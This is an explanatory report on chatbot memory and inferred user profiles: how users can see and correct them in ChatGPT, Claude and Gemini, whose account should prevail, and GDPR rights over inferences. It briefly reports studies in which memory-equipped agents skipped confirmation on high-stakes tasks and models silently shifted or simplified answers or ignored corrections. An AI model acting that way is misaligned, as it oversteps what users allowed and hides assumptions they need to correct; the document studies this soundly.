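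These are the impressions of a few people who knew which setting they had chosen, and nobody compared the answers blind. Still, the impressions fit the earlier experiments in which models answered less accurately when a biography described a user with less education. If a model gives women less detail, a woman who corrects her profile to say she is female can get worse answers. A control for the amount of detail would serve her better, and it would work without recording her gender.

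Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's estimates of them, and six said it could be, particularly when the estimates were wrong. The controls also have people label themselves. One participant pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might not like having to select "low" by hand. Someone who left school early might feel the same about education, even if the setting brought them clearer explanations. No participant had to select a low education level for themselves, because they all had degrees. A button for requesting a simpler explanation would let people get one without labelling themselves.

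### People missing from both studies

Monteiro and colleagues' participants looked back at detailed inferences from months of their own chats, while Chen and colleagues' participants saw four broad labels based on short tasks set by the researchers. This difference may explain why the first group talked more about private matters and one-off requests, and the second more about stereotypes.

Both groups were used to AI, though. Fifteen of the 18 people in the Reflective Layer study used language models daily, and participants needed a ChatGPT history long enough to analyse, which ruled out beginners. In the TalkTuner study, 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before. People with little experience might find a profile more alarming, or might be more inclined to believe a wrong one, but these studies can't show which.

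In both studies, participants also saw their profiles in only one session, with a researcher present and a reason to look closely. People who enjoy a dashboard once may lose interest and stop checking it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gives some reason for this doubt. It tested an interface that showed people designing a chatbot how its personality was likely to turn out. Participants trusted the chatbot more and liked the interface, but did not change their behaviour as the researchers had expected.

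Neither study measured learning. In the TalkTuner study, participants asked for advice on outfits, trips and exercise. People can notice a poor answer and check the dashboard more easily in these tasks than they could with an explanation.

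## How can a user correct the profile, and does the correction last?

People who saw their inferred profiles wanted the wrong entries corrected. Chatbots now offer several ways to do this, but most change only part of the information the system has about the user. Suppose a biologist who teaches statistics asks a chatbot what a p-value is, and later asks about standard deviations and confidence intervals, because she wants plain wording for a handout. The chatbot concludes that she is a beginner in statistics. The mistake, or the questions that led to it, can then be in four places: the log of her chats, a stored statement about her, a summary the system writes from many chats, and her current conversation.

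### From a remark in the chat to an off switch

These controls run roughly from weakest to strongest, judged by how much they affect what the system does later.

| What the user does | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Says so in the chat | The rest of the conversation, and later ones if the system saves the remark | The old chats, and sometimes the old statement |
| Writes custom instructions | The guidance that every new conversation starts with | The inferred profile, which may now contradict the instructions |
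| Deletes an entry | One stored statement | The chats behind it |
| Edits an entry | What that statement says | The chats, and other entries with the same mistake |
| Fixes an attribute's value | That attribute, whatever the system infers later | Inferences about related attributes |
| Rejects the evidence for an inference | Every conclusion that rests on that evidence, if the system recalculates | Other evidence that points the same way |
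| Switches inference off | The building or use of a stored profile | Usually the chats, and the model's reaction to the current conversation |

The easiest way for a user to correct the profile is to tell the assistant that it is wrong. Google recommends this in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, its announcement of a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and searches. In Google's example, a parent has hundreds of photos from a golf course, and Gemini may conclude that they love golf when they go only because their son plays. The parent can then tell Gemini "I don't like golf". The photos remain, so the correction works only if Gemini stores the remark and retrieves it when it is relevant.

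Custom instructions are more dependable because the system doesn't have to decide whether to save them. The biologist could write in them that she teaches statistics, without having to find the wrong entry. But that entry would remain, so the system would hold two conflicting accounts of her. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, political opinions affected ChatGPT's answers in much the same way whether they were in custom instructions or in memory, so she can't assume that an instruction will override a memory.

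Editing a wrong inference is often better than deleting it. For example, a system might label a statistics teacher a "beginner in statistics" because she asks basic questions when writing handouts. If she deletes that entry, the profile has nothing on her knowledge of statistics, and her next few handout questions can lead the system to the same conclusion. If she changes it to "teaches statistics and asks basic questions to find plain wording for students", the entry corrects the inference and explains her questions, so further basic questions should no longer lead the system to label her a beginner.

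Few consumer products let users set an attribute to a fixed value. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a profile in the business version of Gemini where users set their own name, role and industry. Fixing her role would help the biologist less than fixing her level of knowledge, because a system could still infer from "biologist" that she is weak in statistics.

Rejecting the evidence behind a conclusion can correct more of the profile than editing that conclusion. The three handout questions may also have led the system to conclude that she is new to research, or that she likes short answers. If she could mark those questions as written on behalf of her students, the system could withdraw all of these conclusions together, but only if it had recorded which chats each one came from.

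Switching inference off is the bluntest control, because it also costs the user any accurate and useful memories.

### User models designed for correction

Researchers call a user model scrutable if the people it describes can inspect and change it. The computer scientist Judy Kay, of the University of Sydney, developed the idea from the 1990s onwards. Her design keeps evidence separate from conclusions. The system adds each observation to a list along with its source, which might be an exercise, a stereotype or the user's own statement, and works out a conclusion only when a program requests one. A user's correction joins the list as evidence, and a program can be set to give the user's own statements the most weight.

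Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation*, distinguish open, scrutable and explained user models. An open model lets users see how the system represents them, a scrutable one also lets them edit it or add information, and an explained one shows how the system arrived at it. Guesmi and colleagues found very few recommender systems that explained the user model.

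RIMA recommends scientific papers to researchers. It extracts keywords from the papers a person has published, matches them to Wikipedia articles to merge synonyms and remove noise, and displays the resulting interests as a word cloud. Hovering over an interest shows whether it came from the person's papers or the person added it. Clicking on it opens the papers it came from, with the term highlighted, and shows which algorithm extracted it. A "How?" button shows a flowchart of the whole process.

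This method would be harder to use in a chatbot. RIMA draws its inferences from words that appear in the papers, so highlighting those words explains most of the inference. But the phrase "beginner in statistics" appears nowhere in the biologist's questions. A link back to them would show her what text the model had used, but not why it mistook a teacher's questions for a beginner's.

There is less evidence on whether scrutable models make profiles more accurate. In Guesmi and colleagues' study, 31 people with at least one publication explored RIMA, looked at its explanations and rated them for trust, transparency and other qualities. The ratings depended on how detailed the explanation was and on the person's characteristics. One question was about whether the explanation let people give feedback on how well the system understood their preferences. But participants weren't asked to correct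 their profiles, so the ratings can't show whether corrections would have improved the profiles.

An earlier experiment did involve editing. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) let people view and change the interest profile that a news site used to choose their articles. People liked having this control and trusted the system more, but their edits could make its recommendations worse. People may not be very good at guessing which keywords will find them good articles. The biologist has much better grounds for saying that she teaches statistics. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat higher trust as a sign that a profile has improved.

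### ChatGPT

Some ChatGPT users can switch between the newer memory, with its summary, and the older list of saved memories.

The summary does not show everything ChatGPT uses. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The biologist might therefore find nothing about statistics in the summary and still get beginners' explanations.

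ChatGPT may also list, under an individual answer, the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. She can open these sources, delete some of them, or mark one as not relevant. Among the three main chatbots, this is probably the closest she can get to rejecting the evidence. But OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor, and doesn't explain whether marking a source as irrelevant affects later answers.

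If the summary does contain the mistake, she can type a correction or highlight the passage and correct it there. She may also see an option called "Don't mention this again", which reduces references to the information but leaves the original source in place, so it is closer to restriction than to correction. It works better for a painful subject than for a wrong estimate of her knowledge, because a chatbot can simplify an explanation without mentioning that it has classed her as a beginner.

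Deleting the chats where she asked the basic questions may not be enough, because a saved memory is stored separately and can remain after its source chat is deleted. In its instructions for removing information, OpenAI lists the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps as separate places to clear, and warns that updates take time. The instructions don't specify whether the summary drops a statement automatically when its only source chat is deleted, so a user who wants to be sure has to correct the summary as well as delete the chat.

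Turning memory off has a similar gap. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but keeps past chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. If the biologist reset everything in March and turned memory on again in June, ChatGPT could treat her as a beginner again because of questions she asked in January.

### Claude

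Claude's memory is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, everything Claude remembers appears in a list of topics, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Users can also tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something, and the update applies from the next conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the August 2026 announcement of this design, gives the example of a user who corrects a company's outdated name in one file, after which Claude uses the right name in every later conversation.

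The new design also changed what happens when a user deletes a chat. In the older version, which some business customers still have, Claude summarised past chats every 24 hours and removed deleted ones from the summary. In the new version, Claude writes memories during the conversation, and they stay when the user deletes it. The biologist can therefore no longer remove the wrong inference by deleting her handout chats, but if she corrects it, the correction should also remain after she deletes the chat where she made it.

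Besides drawing on the list of topics, Claude can search a subscriber's past conversations when asked to, a feature with its own setting. It could come across the question about p-values this way even after she has corrected the memory. Each project, a workspace with its own chats, has its own memory, so a correction made outside a project might not apply to the conversations inside it.

Users can pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops Claude from using or adding to them. Conversations held during the pause aren't added later. Resetting memory permanently deletes everything in it. The new version saves memories as people chat instead of summarising old conversations, so the same mistake is probably less likely to return after a reset in Claude than in ChatGPT. Users can also turn memory off for a single chat, though Claude can still find that chat in later searches.

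### Gemini

Google added a similar page to Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that the page sorts personal details into categories such as work and interests, and that users can edit or remove them and see a history of changes. Officially, the page is only for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan and use Gemini in English, although Keverenge could open it on a free account in another country.

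Users can edit the text or type an instruction. If the instruction is unclear, Gemini may ask what they mean, according to HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「メモリーの要約」が追加*, a Japanese news report. This is useful for corrections because people often point out an error without giving the correct information.

Information from other Google products is harder to remove. If Gemini learned something from a connected app such as Gmail, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect the app, because Gemini may otherwise find it again in a remaining chat or in the app. Changes to the underlying data, such as deleting an email, may take days to affect Gemini. No single button deletes everything. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) explains that users have to disable memory, delete their chats and turn off the setting that saves their activity.

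Gemini does let users select "Try without personalization" under a personalised answer to get a second version, which is especially useful for explanations. If the second answer to the biologist's question is much more advanced, she has good evidence that something in her profile is making the first one simpler, even if she can't find the entry. With a little more work, users can make a similar comparison in ChatGPT by repeating the question in a temporary chat without personalisation, or in Claude by using an incognito chat.

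None of the three companies describes a setting for how much a user knows about a particular subject. Users have to describe this in words and rely on the model to interpret them.

### "I am not a beginner in statistics"

Suppose the biologist types this sentence into a chatbot that stores statements and also writes a summary in the background. The sentence joins, say, 12 earlier basic questions in the chat log. The log now contains one piece of evidence that she is not a beginner and 12 that seem to show she is.

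The system might then replace the stored statement with the correction, keep both, delete the old statement without saving the correction, or do nothing. Only replacement leaves the profile clearly right. Keeping both leaves a contradiction, so later answers may rely on either statement, and deletion alone leaves the profile with nothing on that point. In Sun and colleagues' pilot, whose instructions discouraged deletions, no model removed an inference because the user had contradicted it.

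Then the background process rereads the chats and writes a new summary. If it treats her correction as one more message, her earlier questions can outweigh it. Suppose the process starts from even odds and each basic question doubles the odds that she is a beginner. After 12 questions, the odds are 4,096 to one. Even if the process treats her correction as 100 times as likely to come from someone who isn't a beginner, the odds are still about 41 to one, or about a 98% chance that she is a beginner. This overstates the evidence because the 12 questions all came from the same handout and are hardly independent. But a process without information about the handout would have no basis for discounting them. A language model doesn't literally multiply odds like this, and a good one would probably give a direct statement much more weight. It could still make the same kind of mistake by overlooking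 one short sentence among many basic questions.

The correction may also fade, as older statements do in Shaikh and colleagues' design. With a decay score of 0.1, a correction made a month ago would keep about 0.25% of its relevance, while a mistaken inference from a basic question asked yesterday would keep 82%. The software would be much more likely to find the new mistake than the old correction. A lower decay score would prevent this, but the model sets the score, and it might set it too high if it treats "not a beginner" as a comment on one answer.

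To prevent this, the system would have to store the correction itself as evidence. A good record would include what she rejected, when and why: "The user said on 3 March that she is not a beginner in statistics; she asks basic questions for a handout." The background process would have to check every new summary against these records, and it would need a different kind of evidence, such as a mistake in her own reasoning, to infer again that she is a beginner. This is close to Kay's design, in which the user's statement stays on the list with its source.

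Keeping a record of corrections can be a problem when people want something forgotten. Ellis asked Gemini to remember that she had two cats, then removed the fact from the memory summary. Gemini could no longer report how many cats she had, but it still remembered that she had changed something about cats. Such a record is harmless for pets and helpful for the biologist, who wants the system to remember that it was wrong. Someone who had deleted a note about an illness would probably not want Gemini to remember that they had changed something about their health. A system could ask whether the user wants a fact corrected or forgotten, because the two requests call for different records.

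Finally, correcting the memory doesn't remove the plain questions she has already asked in this chat, and the model may go on matching their level. Google notes that if users turn personalisation off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier part as context. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that even something the user has stated outright can lose its effect within a conversation. She may do better to start a new chat once she has corrected the stored statement.

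### Do the systems obey corrections?

Google acknowledges that corrections sometimes don't last. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on how Gemini uses personal data, lists "overlooking corrections" among Gemini's known faults. In the paper's example, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse again. The paper says this often happens with more ambiguous prompts but doesn't give a rate.

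"I am not a beginner in statistics" is ambiguous in the same way because it rules out one level without naming another. A clearer version would be "I teach introductory statistics, so skip the definitions, but explain Bayesian methods from the beginning." This specifies how to handle each topic and is less likely to lead to answers that are too hard.

There is little other direct evidence on whether corrections last in the three products. Ellis's test succeeded, but it involved one explicit fact and apparently one attempt. Dreaming V3's better scores on OpenAI's tests of preferences are a good sign for corrections, because a correction is also something the user said in the past. But the biologist's correction conflicts with a lot of earlier evidence, which a preference like "I'm vegetarian" rarely does.

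A test of whether corrections last would have to separate three failures: the system may not save the correction, may save it but not find it later, or may find it and still write for a beginner. Researchers could give a chatbot a history that implies a user is a beginner, have the user correct it, and then ask questions on the subject after a day, a week and a month, with more basic questions in between. They would compare the answers with those given to a user who never made a correction and to one whose history never suggested they were a beginner. Blind raters would judge the level of the explanations, because a chatbot can acknowledge a correction and then carry on as before. The experiment would be cheap, and a company could run it on every new version of its chatbot's memory.

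### The effort, and who makes it

Even a control that works perfectly helps only the people who use it. To fix the mistake, the biologist has to notice that the answers are too simple, suspect that a stored profile is the cause, find the profile page, recognise the wrong entry and word the correction well. In ChatGPT she may then have to clear the chats and files the entry came from.

Long profiles are harder to check and correct. Monteiro and colleagues' software produced an average of 411 inferences per person. At ten seconds each, reading them would take over an hour, and the list would keep changing. Short summaries are quicker to read, partly because they leave things out.

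The companies don't publish figures on how many people open their memory pages. The closest evidence comes from the University of British Columbia's tutor. A fifth of the students in the first study, and more than half of those with the ordinary button in the second, never opened an explanation that was one click away. A much smaller share of chatbot users probably open the memory page, since it is several menus deep in the settings and they are using the chatbot to get something else done.

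The users who correct their profiles are unlikely to be the ones who most need to, because experts can tell when an explanation is too basic, but beginners who are satisfied with a simplified one have no reason to open a memory page.

Some people do maintain their profiles carefully. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user calls the old list of saved memories a "lightweight configuration layer" and finds the move to a summary very disruptive. The list let this user write and check individual entries, whereas OpenAI designed the summary for people who would rather not maintain anything. The change is easier for most users but gives careful users less precise control.

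Putting the control next to the answer would probably help more people than improving the settings page. A chatbot could display a line such as "Written for someone new to statistics" with a button for a more advanced version, and ask whether to apply the change to this answer or to all answers on the subject. The biologist would then see the system's assumption alongside the answer and could correct it with a click or two. Beginners would also learn from the label that a fuller explanation exists.

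## When the user and the system disagree, whose account should stand?

The biologist was right to reject the label "beginner in statistics", but another user might be wrong to reject it. A chatbot that accepts every correction will sometimes give explanations that are too advanced for the reader, and one that always keeps its own estimate will sometimes explain basic concepts to an expert. Neither policy suits every dispute, because people know some parts of their profile far better than any system does but know surprisingly little about others.

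### The case for the user

Users know things the system doesn't, including what they need the answer for. The biologist knows she asked about p-values for a handout, and the person who wanted a French translation knows whether they are learning French.

Memory can lose the scope of a request even when the user has stated it. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without memory of earlier sessions. After users asked an agent to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, it also skipped confirmation on simulated high-stakes tasks. After users described being harmed by uncritical feedback, models judged later mathematical work, arguments and poems too harshly. The models remembered real requests but applied them more widely than the users intended, and the person who made a request is the obvious authority on how widely it applies.

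These mistakes can also spread between companies. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the user adds a block of text with one click. Gaertner argues that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". If the old assistant guessed wrong, the new one starts with the same mistake.

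Autonomy is a separate reason to let the user's account stand, even if the user is mistaken. An adult who asks for a hard explanation and struggles with it has chosen how to spend their own time, and they can always ask for an easier one.

Being misdescribed can also be a wrong in itself. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. A chatbot that infers a poor education from someone's grammar, and keeps to that estimate after they object, comes close to this, although whether a program can be prejudiced in Fricker's sense is debatable. Objecting also takes work, and people who write less fluently, who already get worse answers, would probably have to do it more often.

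### How well do people know what they know?

The case for the system's account is that people often misjudge their own knowledge. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their abilities with their measured performance. The average correlation was 0.29, with individual meta-analyses ranging from 0.09 to 0.63. If ability and self-ratings both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.29 means that the person with the higher self-rating in a pair has the higher ability about 59% of the time.

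Students grading their own work do somewhat better. León, Panadero and García-Martínez (2023), in *How Accurate Are Our Students?*, reviewed 160 articles covering 29,352 participants. The correlation between students' grades for themselves and experts' grades was about 0.44, and students overestimated themselves by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Individual errors vary much more than that, so a system that lowered every self-rating by the same small amount would correct the average overestimate but leave most of the error.

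In their well-known paper *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) claimed that the least skilled people misjudge themselves most. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. They argued that people need the same skills to recognise a bad answer as to give a good one.

Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight into their own ability. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points and so look the most deluded. The top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 23 points.

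Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, used methods that avoid this problem to study 929 people who had estimated their own intelligence and taken a test. They found no sign that low scorers' estimates were more scattered than high scorers'. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of participants, and a model in which low performers were also worse at telling whether they had answered correctly fitted the data better.

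Both sides accept that low scorers overestimate themselves on average, but they disagree about why. If weak readers can't tell when they have misunderstood, asking them again won't help and only a test will. If their self-ratings are just noisy, a better question might be enough. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings were more accurate for specific abilities and for familiar or simple tasks. "Have you ever calculated a standard deviation?" should therefore get a more reliable answer than "How good are you at statistics?"

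None of this shows that the system's estimate is better. Even Corbett and colleagues' tutor, which had marked answers to work from, was not very good at telling individual students apart, and most chatbots have much weaker evidence. ExPerT uses people's own ratings as the standard of truth, so whenever it disagrees with a user, it is wrong by its own measure. A system has grounds to dispute someone's account of their knowledge only if it has a different kind of evidence, such as their mistakes.

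When the system does have such evidence, the best estimate usually uses both accounts. Suppose the user's rating and the system's estimate each correlate at 0.44 with what the person really knows, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two then correlates at about 0.57.

### Tutors that let learners dispute the estimate

Researchers who build tutoring systems have worked on these disputes since the 1990s, using open learner models, which show learners the system's estimate of them. The designs differ in what happens when the learner disagrees:

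| Design | What the learner does | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | Changes the estimate | The learner's word |
| Persuadable | Claims to know more or less, then takes a short test | The test result |
| Negotiated | Discusses the estimate with the system, and both give reasons | Agreement, a compromise or a test |

*Did I Say What I Think I Said, And Do You Agree With Me?* (Bull and Pain, 1995) presents Mr Collins, a program that taught learners where to put pronouns in European Portuguese sentences. It kept two confidence ratings for each rule, its own and the learner's. If the two differed, the learner could ask for the reasons behind the program's rating, challenge it or offer to be tested, and the program could justify its rating or propose a compromise. Because neither rating replaced the other, any disagreement stayed on record.

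Mabbott and Bull (2006), in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, asked a small group of students which kind of control they wanted. The students tended to be wary of editing the model freely and more comfortable when the system checked their claims. It makes sense that students would accept less autonomy to get an accurate estimate, because the estimate decides what they practise next. Someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot has less reason to want their corrections checked.

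Negotiation may also change how learners see themselves. In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) gave some primary-school children a learner model they could only look at and others one they could also discuss with a chatbot. Both groups' self-assessments became more accurate, and the chatbot group's improved more. But accuracy was measured as closeness to the system's own estimate, so children who simply adopted the system's view would also have scored as more accurate.

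The evidence on learning is mixed. Long and Aleven (2017), in *Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model*, ran two classroom experiments with 302 pupils aged about 12 to 14 learning to solve equations. In the smaller experiment, pupils learned more with an open model that prompted them to assess themselves. In the larger one, the open model helped only pupils who also shared control over which problems to do next. Seeing an estimate seems more useful to people who can act on it, as a chatbot user could by choosing the level of the next explanation.

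### When the user has to supply proof

ChatGPT also estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and if the user disagrees with the estimate, their word is not enough to settle it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the system combines the user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, and patterns of use over time. If it estimates that the user is probably a minor, it adds extra protections.

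An adult misclassified as under 18 can regain full access by taking a selfie, which goes to an identity-verification company called Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so an account can move into the teen version after years of adult use. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. For teenagers who turn 18, OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic move to the adult version, but this is still rolling out, and anyone not yet covered has to verify their age.

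OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the system misclassifies adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been stuck in teen mode, but gives no indication of how often this happens. Even a fairly accurate system would misclassify many adults, because adults probably far outnumber minors. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor, and the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults.

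Those adults must submit a picture of their face to prove their age. Some users in TechRadar's report objected to this as an invasion of privacy. When OpenAI first announced the plan, it said that some people might have to show an identity document, and called the scheme "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The announcement followed lawsuits alleging that chatbots played a role in teenagers' suicides.

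Age differs from knowledge of statistics in ways that justify treating it differently. A teenager who wants the adult version has an obvious motive to lie, treating a child as an adult could do serious harm, and age is easy to prove. Few people gain anything by pretending to understand p-values, and those who overstate their knowledge mostly inconvenience themselves, so the argument for demanding proof of age doesn't carry over to explanations.

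Age prediction is better for users than ordinary personalisation in one respect, though. OpenAI tells users when it has moved them to the teen version and how to appeal, but a chatbot that starts writing for a beginner usually gives no such notice.

### Asking, stating the assumption, or leaving the choice open

The simplest way to avoid many of these disputes is to ask people first, which seems to satisfy them at least as well as inference does. In the follow-up to the ExPerT study, people liked answers written for their declared level about as much as answers written for the inferred level, and inferring the level had not really removed the need to ask them.

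Questions can bring out things that people wouldn't think to mention. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas (2023) had a language model interview people and then predict their decisions in new cases, such as moral dilemmas. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and people found them less effort. That experiment was about preferences, which people are a good authority on. To find out what people know, it may be better to give them a task.

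Kalyuga and Sweller (2004) developed a very short test of this kind in *Measuring Knowledge to Optimize Cognitive Load Factors During Instruction*. They briefly showed learners a problem and asked only for the next step towards solving it. Experts can skip several steps because they recognise the type of problem, while beginners give a small first step or none. Scores correlated with those on full-length tests at up to 0.92, far above any figure for self-ratings.

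*Rapid Dynamic Assessment of Expertise to Improve the Efficiency of Adaptive E-Learning* (2005) tested whether people learned algebra better when a tutor adjusted its teaching to their results on quick tests. Each learner had a partner who received the same sequence of instruction, whatever the partner's own results. The learners whose own results had shaped the teaching gained more. This is better evidence for tailoring than most, because both groups got the same material and only its fit to the learner differed. However, school algebra problems have clear next steps, and tailoring would be harder to test this way on questions about vaccines or contract law.

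A chatbot can state its assumption about the user next to each answer, since it can't test them before every one. The assumption is easier to accept and correct if it names a specific idea, as in "This assumes you haven't learned about standard deviations", because the user only has to say that they have. The system then needs to store very little about anyone.

Layered explanations go further and let the reader choose how much detail to see. They start with a short answer, and the reader can open the definitions, the worked example or the technical detail. The system needs no profile, so nobody has to correct one. But many people never open the extra layers, as happened with the British Columbia tutor, so the first layer has to include anything a reader needs for their decision. In the booster example, that would include the dispute over whether adults need routine boosters, while the explanation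 of plasma cells would go in a layer below.

Little research compares all of these options directly. An experiment could randomly assign people to a chatbot that infers their level, asks for it, states its assumption or offers explanations in layers, give every group the same questions, and then test what people learned and record how long they took. Without that comparison, asking or stating the assumption looks like the safer choice for most explanations, because the reader can see a mistake and loses a few seconds to it.

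### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now covers guesses of this kind in much more detail than it once did. The *Model Spec* (2025) treated wrong assumptions mainly as a danger when a model takes action. For example, a model asked to clean up a user's desktop should not delete all their files. The model was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and ask questions where appropriate.

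The version of October 2026 adds a subsection on using context, including memories. The rules that matter most for inferred profiles, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, are these:

- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred.
- It should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
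- Preferences it has inferred must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly to get wrong, it should state its assumption or ask.
- Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

On paper, this settles most disputes in the user's favour. If the biologist says "skip the definitions", the system should not bring them back because it infers that she is a beginner. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage from the new Spec warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

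The guidance is less clear about explanations that the model tailors without being asked. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling the model to work context in silently or naturally where possible. This is polite when the context is someone's favourite camera, but when it is their level of knowledge, it hides an assumption they would need to see in order to correct. Cornelißen gives an easy example of when to ask, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check before paying a company whose bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case is whether to tell a reader that an answer assumes they are a beginner.

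According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec also lets users ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. A model that followed this rule would not shift its explanation of a policy towards the politics it had inferred, whereas GPT-4o did in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment.

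Anthropic's guidance for Claude relies more on judgement than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also count unnecessary clarifying questions as a fault, at least on simple tasks Claude carries out on its own. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not be condescending about their ability to handle information.

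According to the constitution, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. The right amount of explanation therefore depends on the person's goal as well as their knowledge. The constitution also describes it as a fault when an overcautious assistant gives people a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them why. That passage concerns caution over possible harm, but an explanation that a system simplifies for a supposed beginner without saying so has much the same effect on the reader.

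Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In Lampinen's experiments, for example, models turned requests about one kind of task into general habits, which OpenAI's models should not do under the new Spec. The paper appeared a week after the Spec, so those models almost certainly predate it. Repeating the experiments with newer models would show whether the written rule has made a difference.

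## What rights does the law give people over inferences about them?

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their guidance at any time, but a company can't withdraw the rights that data-protection law gives people. Legislators wrote much of that law with records such as addresses and bank details in mind, and it fits inferences less neatly. If a chatbot has stored the label "low statistical ability" about the biologist who teaches statistics, her rights depend on where she lives, who uses the label and whether it counts as a fact.

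### Seeing the label and contesting it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a very similar law when it left. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their work performance, health, interests or behaviour. These are only examples, so a chatbot that estimates someone's ability in statistics is also profiling them.

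Article 15 lets the biologist ask for a copy of her data. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who has received it and, if she didn't supply it herself, where it came from. It normally has a month to reply. In its 2023 guidelines on access, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, interprets this right as covering conclusions a company has drawn. But the company can only copy what it holds. If the model guesses her level from her wording and the guess isn't stored, she will receive her chats but not the guess.

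Article 16 gives her the right to correction. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to rectification* explains that a company must correct inaccurate data without undue delay, and that people can supply more information to have incomplete data completed. Article 18 lets her insist that the company stop using a disputed entry while it checks it. Article 21 also lets her object to profiling if the company's legal ground for it is its own "legitimate interests", and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

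### Can an inference be inaccurate?

Article 16 applies only to data that are inaccurate or incomplete, and a company could argue that its label is an opinion. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, suggest different answers. Both interpret the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the directive defined personal data in almost the same way.

In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU considered internal notes that Dutch officials wrote on residence permit applications. Each note contained the applicant's details and a legal analysis of the application. The ministry released these notes on request until 2009, when it stopped because requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officials had become less willing to write down their views. The Court held that the applicant's details were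 personal data but the analysis was not, because it was information about how the authority applied the law. It reasoned partly that an applicant can't check a legal analysis for accuracy.

Korff (2014), a professor of international law, called this restriction wrong and wanted the GDPR to reverse it. Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Access to Personal Data and the Right to Good Governance*, also found the judgment disappointing at first glance, but thought it left applicants enough grounds to get access in future cases.

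The CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) is much more helpful to the biologist. Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person. The examiner's comments qualified because they expressed an opinion of Nowak's knowledge and competence. The inference "low statistical ability" is very similar to an examiner's comment, so it is almost certainly personal data.

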